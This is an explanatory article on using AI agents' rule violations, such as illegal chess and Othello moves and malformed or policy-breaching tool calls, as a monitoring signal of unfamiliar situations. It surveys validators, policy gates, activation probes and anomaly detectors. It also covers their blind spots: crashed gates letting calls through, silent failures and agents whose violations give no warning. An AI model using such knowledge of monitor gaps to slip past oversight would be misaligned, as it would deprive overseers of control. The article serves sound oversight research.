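# Rule violations as an early warning that an AI agent is in an unfamiliar situation

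## What counts as a rule violation, and what it might reveal

An *AI agent* is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, which a program or machine then carries out. Examples include a chess program and customer-service software that changes airline bookings. Agents occasionally commit *rule violations*, which are attempts to do something the rules forbid, such as moving a bishop through a pawn or calling a tool that does not exist.

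People who oversee agents are interested in rule violations because they are easy to detect. A short program can check whether a chess move is legal without evaluating whether it is good. If agents also break rules more often in situations unlike those in their training, a rising count of violations could warn an overseer that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, perhaps early enough for a person to take over.

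### The agent loop

Most software agents today consist of a large language model and a *harness*, the software that presents tools to the model, checks its calls and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's functions include determining when validation runs and how the agent recovers from a failure.

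One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. *Observe.* The harness gives the model the task, the history so far and the latest result.
2. *Propose.* The model outputs an action, for instance a tool call with its arguments.
3. *Validate.* A *validator*, a program that checks whether the current state allows the proposed action, accepts or rejects it.
4. *Execute.* The environment carries out an accepted action and returns a new observation. After a rejection the model usually gets an error message and another try.

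Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, write the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, and the history $\tau_t$ holds the task, the tool descriptions and every earlier action and observation. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule for drawing an action from the history, and the environment answers with a new state and a new observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = E.\text{STEP}(s_t, a_t).$$

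Their harness places a check between the two expressions, which either passes $a_t$ on for execution or blocks it and returns a message to the model. The check has direct access to the state $s_t$, while the model has to infer from the history what the state permits.

The validator can be in the harness, the environment or the server that offers a tool. Barbaste and colleagues describe how the harness in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, moves each tool call through a "Validating" stage before an "Executing" one. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles for AI models, the puzzle environment checks each action, and an illegal action leaves the puzzle unchanged and uses up one turn. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of a connection standard that covers tool calls, requires the server offering a tool to validate every input. One agent may face all of these checks in a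 row, and a violation that the harness stops never reaches the server's error log.

### The violation rate

Write $L(s)$ for the set of actions that the rules allow in state $s$. A proposed action $a$ is a rule violation when $a \notin L(s)$. The *violation rate* is the probability that a proposal falls outside the set:

$$v = P(a_t \notin L(s_t)).$$

An overseer with a log of $n$ proposals estimates $v$ by dividing the number of violations by $n$.

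The set $L(s)$ differs from state to state, but the rules that generate it can stay fixed. Chess is a clear example because its rules of legality are identical in every position, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) points out. An agent that had fully mastered these rules would have $v = 0$ in ordinary and bizarre positions alike. If $v$ rises in strange positions, a change in the rules cannot be the reason.

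A count of rule violations has to include the actions an agent proposes before any correction. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how easily violations can otherwise go unrecorded. Its test agent walks around a grid and picks up objects, and a checker called WALL-E screens each action first. If the agent tries to walk into a wall, WALL-E returns an explanation, the agent reconsiders, and the environment registers no step. An invalid action that WALL-E does not cover fails in the environment and counts as a step. If an agent makes 20 proposals and such a checker rejects 6, the violation rate is 30 percent, but the environment's log shows 14 steps and no violations.

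### Three kinds of violation

The actions outside $L(s)$ fall into three groups, and each group demands more knowledge of the validator than the one before.

- A *malformed action* breaks the required format. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol includes a weather tool with one required argument, a location. A call that leaves the location out is malformed, and so is a call to a misspelled tool name. The validator needs only the list of tools and their formats.
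- An *inadmissible action* has the right format, but the current state does not permit it. A proposal to amend the same standard, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that receives a correctly written date in the past. The format check passes. To reject the call, the validator must know today's date.
- A *constraint breach* is an executable action that crosses a limit set by people. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, describe an airline tool that checks whether a reservation exists and then cancels it, even where the airline's policy forbids the cancellation because of the fare class or because the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Here the validator needs the policy itself, in a form that a program can apply.

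The set of allowed actions in state $s$ is $L(s) = F \cap E(s) \cap C(s)$, where $F$ is the set of well-formed actions, $E(s)$ is the set the environment can execute, and $C(s)$ is the set within limits set by humans. Assigning each violation to the first of these checks that it fails splits the overall rate $v$ into three rates that add up to it. Separating them is useful because a new tool format might raise the first rate without changing the others.

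Unlike other rule violations, constraint breaches leave no trace without a special check. Reddy and colleagues call the airline tool "policy-permissive" because it executes any well-formed call, including a forbidden cancellation. A "self-enforcing" tool would test the policy first and return an error. Their remedy is a *gate*, a small function that reads the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject" before anything changes. It takes little compute because it doesn't call a language model. Gates work only for rules that a program can decide from the call and the current state, such as a refund deadline, and not for an instruction to treat customers fairly.

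Published counts of "illegal" or "invalid" actions differ in what they include. Pleiss and colleagues count both unreadable and rule-breaking chess moves as illegal. *MindTopo* records malformed output separately and excludes failed connections to the model from the count. Excluding connection failures also matters when using existing error logs. The Model Context Protocol, for example, groups unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors as "protocol errors", so an overseer who simply counted them could mistake a server outage for a confused agent.

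Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. The flight-date proposal followed a case in which the coding tool Cursor sent a date in the wrong year and then repeated the identical call three times, because the error message never reached the model. That is one mistake if only the first attempt at each step counts, and several if every proposed call does. Either convention works if it stays fixed, because a warning depends on a change in $v$ and not on its absolute level.

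### Why an unwise action does not count

*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a language-model agent's action as invalid only if the environment will not carry it out or does not recognize the command in that state. A bad but legal action, like giving away a queen in chess, would not count. The paper identifies invalid actions in three text environments by the environment's reply. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an action is invalid if the reply is exactly "Nothing happens." In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the sign is "Invalid action!", and in TextCraft, a crafting game modeled on Minecraft, it is any reply that begins with "Could not".

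An agent that searches every cabinet for an apple that is in the fridge wastes time, but each of its actions is valid. Buying the wrong shirt is also a valid action. Wen and colleagues capture such errors with two other measures, the share of tasks the agent completes and the number of steps it takes.

This strictness is justified because calling an action unwise requires knowing the goal and at least one sensible way to reach it. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) use the term "semantic misuse" for calls that fit the required format but do not help with the task. To identify them, they specify acceptable sequences of calls for every task, have two people label a sample of runs, and provide a procedure for settling disagreements. An overseer has no list of acceptable sequences for a task that nobody anticipated, which is where a warning would be most useful,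 but does have the rules before the task begins.

The definition includes some trivial cases. *RewardFlow* (2026) reproduces an ALFWorld episode in which an agent standing at cabinet 1 issues the command to go to cabinet 1. This counts as an invalid action, but it is redundant and harmless. Nothing happens, and the agent opens the cabinet on its next turn.

This definition also leaves out serious errors. The forbidden airline cancellation would be valid because the environment executes it, and it would count as a violation only if a gate that contains the policy checked the action. An agent can also fail a task through legal actions alone, which is a *silent failure* that doesn't appear in any count of violations.

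### Unfamiliar, failing or dangerous

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets. Situations like those in training are *in-distribution*, and others are *out-of-distribution*. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, distinguish two main types of shift in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but means the same thing, as when fog or a new camera alters the picture. In a semantic shift, the content itself changes, for example because a new kind of object appears in the scene. Software agents face shifts too. The Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools, so an agent can encounter tools it has never used.

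A rule violation might be evidence that an agent has moved into an unfamiliar situation, that its task will fail, or that harm is near. These claims have separate probabilities, and an agent's record can support one without supporting the others.

Many safety monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead catch incorrect outputs, since a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. A monitor that is excellent at detecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore give a false impression of safety. Dario and colleagues treat danger as separate from both unfamiliarity and error, since a system that leaves the conditions its engineers designed it for may perform worse without necessarily causing a safety problem.

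Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), a robotics paper, treats it as an early warning, because an unfamiliar state may not be a failure yet but could lead to one. The robot in the paper runs separate detectors for unfamiliar states and for failures, because each catches problems that the other misses.

The plausible interpretation of a violation depends partly on its kind. A malformed tool call never runs, so it does no damage and matters only for what it suggests about the agent. A call that breaches a constraint can do damage if the tool executes it, but it may reveal little about whether the situation is unfamiliar to the agent, since an agent can misapply a cancellation policy to an ordinary request.

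### The proposal as four links

The idea of using violations as an early warning rests on a chain of four claims, and any one of them can fail.

1. *Distribution shift raises the violation rate.* The rate must be clearly higher in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. An agent that stays within the rules while it is lost breaks this link. So does an agent with badly described tools, which may violate rules so often on routine work that a further rise is hard to notice.

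2. *Violations can be seen cheaply.* Someone must have written the rules in a form that a program can check, and the log must keep the rejected proposals. Board games meet the first condition completely, company policies only in part. A faulty validator can also hide violations: in the system of Reddy and colleagues, a gate that crashes lets the call through.

3. *Violations appear early enough.* The *detection delay* is the number of actions between the start of a shift and the alarm. It has to be shorter than the number of actions between the start of the shift and the damage. If the first violation is an irreversible payment that the tool carries out, the alarm arrives too late. A validator that blocks the payment gains some time, though only against the violations it can recognize.

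4. *Someone can act on the alarm.* The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call. That is a recommendation, and denying one call is much easier than taking over a half-finished task.

If each of the four links held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time, because $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Improving the validator would not help an operator if nobody reads the alarms.

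Parts of the chain already exist in ordinary software. Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent, stops after a set number of malformed outputs in a row. This is a crude violation counter, and it ends the run without passing the work to anyone. OpenCode, another coding agent, asks the user for permission to continue after three identical tool calls in a row, but all three calls may be within the rules.

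## Why unfamiliar situations lead to illegal actions

The argument starts from the claim that distribution shift raises the violation rate, even though the rules usually stay the same when the situation changes. One explanation, supported by experiments on board games and software tools, is that a model can learn to produce legal actions without learning what makes them legal.

### Learned rules and learned habits

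A model has *learned a rule* if it obeys the rule wherever it applies. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls such a model sound, meaning that its next action is legal after every legal sequence of earlier actions. A *learned habit* is a pattern that produces legal actions in situations common in training but may fail in others.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program with the habit of picking a column at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. The same habit fails badly near the end of the game, because when only one column is still open, six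 of the seven choices are illegal.

Training on examples does little to favor the rule over the habit. The model's score depends on how well it predicts the actions in the examples, so its behavior in situations absent from them has no effect on the score. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, put this in terms of probability. The probability of an action $a$ after a history $x$ is

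$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{p(x, a)}{p(x)}.$$

If $x$ never occurs in the training distribution, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. Two models can therefore fit the training data equally well but act differently after $x$.

If an agent breaks the rules only through a habit, its violation rate $v$ is roughly $h \times c$, where $h$ is the share of its actions that come from the habit and $c$ is the share of situations in which the habit produces an illegal action. In familiar situations $c$ is close to zero, so $v$ is too, even if $h$ is large. If $h$ is 0.5 and a shift to unfamiliar situations raises $c$ from 0.01 to 0.4, the violation rate rises from 0.5% to 20%.

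### Replacing moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues looked for models' habits by putting them in unfamiliar situations. One test used Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current board and whose turn it is.

They compared two models from an earlier study. One had learned from real championship games, the other from synthetic games in which a program chose randomly among the legal moves. Both had seen only lists of moves, never a board. The test ran as follows:

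1. The model proposes the next move of a game.
2. With a fixed probability, the experimenters replace this move with another legal one, chosen at random.
3. The model continues from the altered game.
4. The game counts as valid if every move in it is legal.

| Chance of replacing each move | Valid games, championship model | Valid games, synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
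| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

The two models can be told apart only when some moves are replaced with unusual but legal ones, and a few replacements are enough. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so a 1% chance of replacing each move alters about 45% of games ($1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$). Since 34% of the championship model's games became invalid, roughly three in four of its altered games did, and most altered games contain only one replaced move.

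One illegal move makes a whole game invalid, so the change looks larger in the share of valid games than it would to an overseer who watches single moves. If 5% of moves were illegal, about 5% of 60-move games would be valid ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$). The collapse at 10% replacement could correspond to violations in only about 5% of moves.

The comparison also has a weakness, because random replacements are hardly a shift for the synthetic model, whose training games consisted of random moves. Its steady results could come from familiarity with such games rather than knowledge of the rule. A second test provides evidence against this explanation. Different openings can lead to the same board, and the same continuations are then legal. Vafa and colleagues took pairs of such openings and checked whether the continuations a model rated as likely after one opening were also rated as possible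 after the other. The synthetic model scored 0.98 out of 1. The championship model scored 0.00, so its moves depended on how the board was reached, which does not matter under the rules of Othello.

The training data may explain the difference. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a model can't learn from their games to distinguish legal blunders from illegal moves, whereas random games contain those blunders. But the two collections also differ in size, with about 140,000 championship games and millions of random ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on parts of both collections and tested their next-move predictions on unaltered games. After training on the full collections, the models predicted illegal moves 3 to 14% of the time in championship games and less than 0.1% of the time in random ones. With only 20,000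 training games of either kind, the rates were 5 to 20% for championship games and 24 to 42% for random ones. Models thus seem to need a large number of random games to learn which moves are legal from them. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found that a model trained on 16 million human games withstood random opponents far better than one trained on 10 million random games.

The same fragility appears outside games. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where an illegal action is a turn into a street that does not exist. A model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with other possible turns, that fell to 69%, and with 10% replaced, to 8%. A model trained on random walks through the city still gave valid directions for 97% of trips when half its turns were replaced,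 and for 74% when three quarters were. That model had learned more of the street map than the first, but not all of it, so rule and habit differ in degree.

### Old habits and new tool names

A model that learns Othello from lists of moves has to infer the rules. A software agent calling a tool has an easier task, because the harness lists the available tools in the prompt. The agent only has to copy a name, but habits can still interfere with this.

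Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured these habits by hiding the tool list. They gave six models 300 requests each and collected ten answers per request. The strength of a habit is the share of answers that name the most common tool:

$$S(q) = \max_t \frac{n_t(q)}{10},$$

where $n_t(q)$ is the number of answers to request $q$ that name tool $t$. If a model answers a weather question with `fetch_weather_info` eight times out of ten, $S$ is 0.8. The averages for the six models lay between 0.61 and 0.78, so the models kept naming the same tools although no list was there to suggest them.

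The model then received each request in two settings, with a different tool list in each. In the *aligned* setting, the list contained the tool that the model already preferred. The *conflict* setting replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had an unrelated name and a reworded description, such as `geo_obs_historical` for the weather question. The model could make a correct call in both settings.

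For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the error rate in the aligned setting stayed between 4.8% and 6.2%, regardless of habit strength. In the conflict setting, it rose from 18.3% in the fifth of requests with the weakest habits to 79.0% in the fifth with the strongest. The other five models followed the same pattern. This fits the formula $v \approx h \times c$, since a strong habit raises the error rate only when the tool list contradicts it. Renaming a tool's arguments had a smaller effect. Llama's use of invalid argument names rose from 8.4% to 35.0% between the weakest and strongest habits.

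Larger and newer models make fewer errors but show the same jump. Qi and colleagues gave four of them about 1,000 requests with the standard tools, then replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one that had a different name.

| Model | Wrong tool, standard names | Wrong tool, after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
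| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

These models ran without extended reasoning, which might have led them to check the list more carefully.

The percentages are also an upper limit on rule violations, because they combine two kinds of error. Suppose a user asks for a past exchange rate, and the tool for it is now called `fx_historical_lookup`. An agent that calls the old name, `currency_conversion.get_rate`, produces a malformed action that any validator rejects. An agent that calls the tool for today's rate, which is still on the list, makes a valid call but gets the wrong number. Only the first error would count as a violation.

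#### Signs of conflict inside the model

Qi and colleagues also looked for the conflict in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to an output. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, on the activations from just before the model answers. For the two models they studied most closely, the probe distinguished aligned from conflicting tool lists with about 86% accuracy.

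The probe's score also indicated which calls would go wrong within the conflicting cases, with an AUROC of about 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

To test whether the probe was only reacting to unfamiliar names, the researchers gave tools new names that still fitted the habit, such as `retrieve_weather_data`. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average conflict score was 0.24 with the preferred name, 0.41 with a new name that fitted the habit and 0.81 with a new name that did not. Novelty accounts for some of the increase, but most of it comes from the clash with the habit. If errors follow the same pattern, violations will indicate that a situation contradicts an agent's habits more reliably than they indicate that it is new.

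#### How training can strengthen a habit

Training or steering a model to make fewer tool errors can strengthen its existing habits. Qi and colleagues tested five such methods, each tuned on the standard tools. The methods cut the error rate on those tools by an average of 8.0 percentage points, but on five altered versions of the tools, the increases in error rate added up to 13.5 points. The researchers call this *hallucination escape*. All five methods strengthened the models' existing habits, and the methods that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most.

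One of the methods, Gorilla, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on standard tools from 22.7% to 13.2% but raised it on replaced tools from 50.4% to 58.9%. Errors were about twice as common on replaced tools as on standard ones before Gorilla was applied, and more than four times as common afterward. The agent became less reliable in the new situation, but the change would be easier for a monitor to notice.

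EscapeGuard, the researchers' remedy, increases the model's attention to the tool definitions in the prompt when the probe detects a conflict. With it, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 7.5% of cases with standard tools and 8.6% with replaced ones. A monitor would barely detect the new tool, but there would be little need to, since the agent usually handles it correctly.

### When one rule survives the loss of another

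An agent normally faces several rules at once, and it may have learned some better than others. Mészáros and colleagues studied this with artificial languages in which every training example obeys two rules. In one language, the first rule is that a string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and the second is that every a comes before every b, as in "aabb".

After training, the researchers gave the models openings that already broke the rule about order, such as "bbaab". No continuation can fix the order, but adding one "a" makes the numbers of a's and b's equal. The researchers call it *rule extrapolation* when a model still obeys the rule that can be satisfied.

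The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, followed both rules in 100% of familiar strings. After the broken openings, it still balanced the letters 66% of the time, compared with 15% for random output. The figure was 38% for an LSTM, an older type of network, and 30% for Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer. Both had also followed the rules in every familiar string, with slightly lower prediction error than the Transformer. Performance on familiar strings therefore did not predict which model would keep the rule most often. The paper reports the largest accuracies it observed, so all of these figures are somewhat high.

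The outcome also depended on the rule. The Transformer kept the unbroken rule 98% of the time in a language of nested brackets, but only 19% of the time in a language with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, although random output would almost never succeed there. No architecture was best in every language, and the Transformer did poorly at keeping the number of a's even, including in familiar strings.

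During training on the first language, the Transformer learned to put a's before b's long before it learned to produce equal numbers of them. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that models learn simpler rules first. Their theory gives each possible explanation of the data a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. An explanation ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The theory describes an ideal learner, and it is a conjecture that it applies to real networks. If agents have a similar bias, they should break complicated rules before simple ones when the situation shifts. Inadmissible actions would then be a more sensitive sign of a shift than basic format errors, because the rules for which actions are admissible depend on the current state and are more complicated.

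### Detecting violations without a validator

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) asked whether a model's activations could reveal a violation without a validator. They used OthelloGPT, which still occasionally breaks the rules after training on 20 million synthetic games. When they sampled 1,000 games from its predicted probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move.

Their detector needs no labeled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

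$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the list of 512 numbers that one layer computes at move $t$. It then compares this distance with the average at the same point in 2,000 legal games. Around an illegal move, the steps that follow tend to be unusually short relative to those before it.

This detector reached an AUROC of about 0.68. It worked better for moves that trap no discs (0.76) than for moves onto occupied squares (0.60). The AUROC rose to about 0.75 when the researchers first passed the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents them using a few active features from a large set. A probe trained on labeled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94.

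An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for practical use. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. If 1% of moves were illegal, about 98% of its alarms would be false. It also can't classify a move until three more have been made, whereas Qi and colleagues' probe gives its score before the agent makes a call.

The experiment does not show how such a detector would behave under distribution shift. Cao and colleagues inserted the illegal moves into otherwise ordinary games, so the model had not chosen them. A short program can also detect illegal Othello moves perfectly. The approach would be more useful for rules that nobody can write as a program, such as an instruction to treat customers fairly, but labeled examples for a good probe would also be harder to get for those rules.

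### Agents that give no warning

In the formula $v \approx h \times c$, $v$ can stay near zero in an unfamiliar situation for two reasons. One is that $h$ is small because the agent has learned the rule and follows it everywhere. Its legal actions may still be poor. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) found that at least 96% of a chess model's moves were still legal on most kinds of unfamiliar board, but their agreement with a strong engine's best move mostly fell sharply.

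The other reason is that $c$ is small, because the agent's habit happens to satisfy the rules of the new situation. Suppose a payment tool keeps its name and arguments but starts reading amounts in cents instead of dollars. An agent that keeps calling it as before makes only valid calls, but every payment is 100 times too small.

Better training should reduce $h$, which would make agents safer in one respect but harder to monitor. The results for tool calls suggest that training has not yet removed the warning signal. GPT-6.1 Sol made the fewest errors of the four newer models in both conditions, but its errors still became five times as common when the tool changed.

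Before relying on an agent's violation rate as a warning, an overseer could rename a few tools in a copy of the agent's environment, or replace some of the agent's actions with other legal ones, and see whether violations become more common. If they do not, the violation rate will not reveal similar changes in real use.

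## Illegal moves in board games as positions become unfamiliar

Chess is well suited to testing whether distribution shift raises the rate of rule violations, because researchers can control how strange each position is. Pleiss and colleagues gave large language models 1,500 increasingly strange positions and counted the models' illegal moves.

### Three sets of 500 positions

Outsiders do not know which chess positions a commercial language model saw in training. As a stand-in, the researchers used the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players. They built three sets of 500 positions:

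- *Familiar positions* each occur at least 1,000 times in the database. A program started from the opening position and followed every continuation above this threshold until it had 500.
- *Near-familiar positions* arise after ten random legal moves by each side. The researchers discarded any that the database contained. Most pieces are still on the board, and the pawns are still arranged much as in an ordinary opening.
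- *Random positions* contain the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, which a program scattered over the board. The program kept only positions that the rules permit and that never occur in the database.

The researchers chose ten pieces per side after simulating 50 games between strong engine players. Positions missing from the database contained about 20 pieces on average.

Each model received a position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. It had one attempt to name the best move, without tools, and was warned in the prompt that an illegal move would count as a failure. The models did not play whole games, so each result is a share of separate positions.

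To measure the quality of a move, the researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. They calculated the *centipawn loss*, the value that a move throws away in hundredths of a pawn:

$$\ell = \min\bigl(\max(0,\; e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\bigr),$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the engine's evaluations of the position for the player who moves. The best move has a loss of 0, and giving away a pawn for nothing costs about 100. An illegal move scores 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

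### How the rate of illegal moves rises

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Claude and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Newer models have since replaced every model in the table, so the pattern is more informative than the exact levels.

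The models wrote every move in two notations. The GPT rows use the one that names the start and end squares, as in "e2e4", while the Claude and Gemini rows use standard chess notation, as in "Nf6". In near-familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning broke the rules in 21% of answers in the first notation and about 29% in the second. The rate rose from set to set in both notations. Because the choice of notation affects the rate, small differences between the GPT rows and the others mean little.

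The better models make fewer illegal moves in familiar positions, which makes the rise in random positions easier to notice. GPT-3.5 broke the rules so often in standard openings that its rate in random positions was only 1.5 times as high. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the rate was about 22 times as high. Gemini made 1 illegal move in 500 familiar positions and 258 in 500 random ones. One illegal move is too few for a precise ratio, but even if Gemini's true rate in familiar positions were 1%, about the highest plausible value, its rate in random positions would be about 50 times as high.

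As illegal moves became more common, the legal moves also got worse. In familiar positions, the legal moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. In random positions, the legal moves of all three GPT models at their lowest reasoning settings were no better than random ones. An overseer could therefore have correctly treated a burst of illegal moves from these models as a sign that their legal moves were unreliable too.

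#### Unfinished answers

More than half of Claude's violations in random positions were unfinished answers rather than chess errors in the usual sense. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which is ample for one move and a short explanation in the required format. Claude often wrote out its reasoning first, against the instructions, and reached the limit before finishing. This happened in none of the familiar positions, 1 of the near-familiar ones and 200 of the random ones. Excluding these unfinished answers, Claude's violation rate in random positions falls from 72.0% to 54.3%.

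Unfinished answers are malformed actions, and they became common only in the strangest positions. In near-familiar positions, Claude's illegal moves rose from 2.2% to 17.0% while almost no answers were unfinished. This fits the conjecture that inadmissible actions, such as illegal moves, are a more sensitive sign of a shift than basic format errors. But the number of unfinished answers depends on the token limit, and a higher limit would have turned some of them into complete moves.

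### What more reasoning changes

Moderate reasoning eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in the first two sets and cut their rate in the third from 65.0% to 12.4%. Illegal moves therefore no longer gave a warning in near-familiar positions, although GPT-5 still played worse there than in familiar ones. Its average loss rose from 9 centipawns to 70, without an illegal move in 1,000 answers.

Some of that decline may reflect harder positions. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized engine that considers only legal moves, also played less accurately in some sets than in others, with an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 centipawns.

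For models like GPT-5, the amount of reasoning may be a better signal of unfamiliarity than illegal moves. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position, 11,800 per near-familiar position and 17,000 per random position. Its token use more than tripled from familiar to near-familiar positions, while its violation rate stayed at zero. An overseer could monitor token use as easily as illegal moves, although a difficult problem of a familiar kind might also raise it.

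### The effect of check

Besides being unfamiliar, the random positions more often put the player to move in *check*, which makes most normally legal moves illegal. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and the player must then end the attack at once by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. The player to move was in check in 54.0% of random positions, compared with 3.4% of near-familiar and 0.4% of familiar ones. The program that built the random positions ensured only that the other player was not in check.

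In the formula $v \approx h \times c$, check raises $c$, the share of situations in which a habit produces an illegal action. An agent that moves its pieces correctly but overlooks the attack on its king will usually break the rules. This could happen in an ordinary game, so a rise in violations might reflect a series of checks rather than an unfamiliar situation.

Pleiss and colleagues found that positions with check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the random set. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, at the upper end, made illegal moves in 21.9% of random positions with check and 0.9% of those without. That is about 59 illegal moves with check and 2 without, so check explains almost all of this model's rise in illegal moves.

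A clear rise remains for models with little or no reasoning. GPT-4o's rate in positions without check went from 32.7% in the near-familiar set to 51.7% in the random set. The published totals also set limits for the two newer models:

- *Claude Opus 4.6* failed in 360 random positions, of which at most 270 involved check. It therefore failed in at least 90 of the 230 random positions without check, or 39%, compared with about 2% in familiar positions. These failures include unfinished answers.
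- *Gemini 3 Flash* made 41 illegal moves in near-familiar positions, of which at most 17 involved check. That leaves at least 24 in the 483 positions without check, or 5%. Since every model's rate without check was higher in the random set than in the near-familiar set, Gemini's rate there must be above 5%. It can't exceed about 48%, because check accounted for at least 57% of its violations.

The near-familiar set gives the cleanest evidence that unfamiliarity itself raises the rate of illegal moves, because few of its positions involve check. Gemini's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.2%, and check can explain less than half of that increase.

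The positions also differ in other ways, such as the number of pieces and the number of legal moves. The text describing a random board is also unusual, and a language model may split it into rare fragments that it processes less well. The researchers accept that their design cannot isolate the effect of unfamiliarity from all these differences, but they argue that checking legality is a fixed procedure that should not become harder on a strange board. They support this with an experiment in which chess players had to detect checks on diagrams that used unfamiliar letters instead of the usual piece symbols. The players became slower, but their error rate stayed below 1%. Nobody has tested people on the 1,500 positions.

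### Models that never saw a check in training

A more controlled experiment used check as the unfamiliar situation. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how well developers can keep a model from learning a skill by withholding examples of it. They trained small models to predict the next move in chess games, using only games without checks. They then presented the first check from each of 1,704 new games and compared these models with others of the same sizes trained on all kinds of games.

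The models trained without checks gave legal moves a total probability of 45% to 52%, while the comparison models gave them 85% to 91%. An agent that sampled its moves from these probabilities would break the rules about half the time in the first case and 9% to 15% of the time in the second.

The comparison separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity, which Pleiss and colleagues could not fully do. Check is difficult even for models that have seen it many times, as their violation rate of 9% to 15% indicates. Never having seen a check makes violations about four to five times as common. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, but the largest had just 163 million parameters, and the researchers trained only one model of each size.

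Tests of a related model show that the violations were learned habits, moves the model would have played in an ordinary position. The model read games that contained checks, but the researchers excluded the replies to check from its training signal. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been under attack, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

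The models trained without checks were still good at choosing among the legal replies. Their top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for the comparison models and 29% for a random choice among the legal replies. If a validator had blocked the illegal moves, these agents might have played almost as well as the others. An observer could have correctly inferred from a high violation rate that the situation was unfamiliar, but would have been wrong to infer that the agents' legal moves were also poor.

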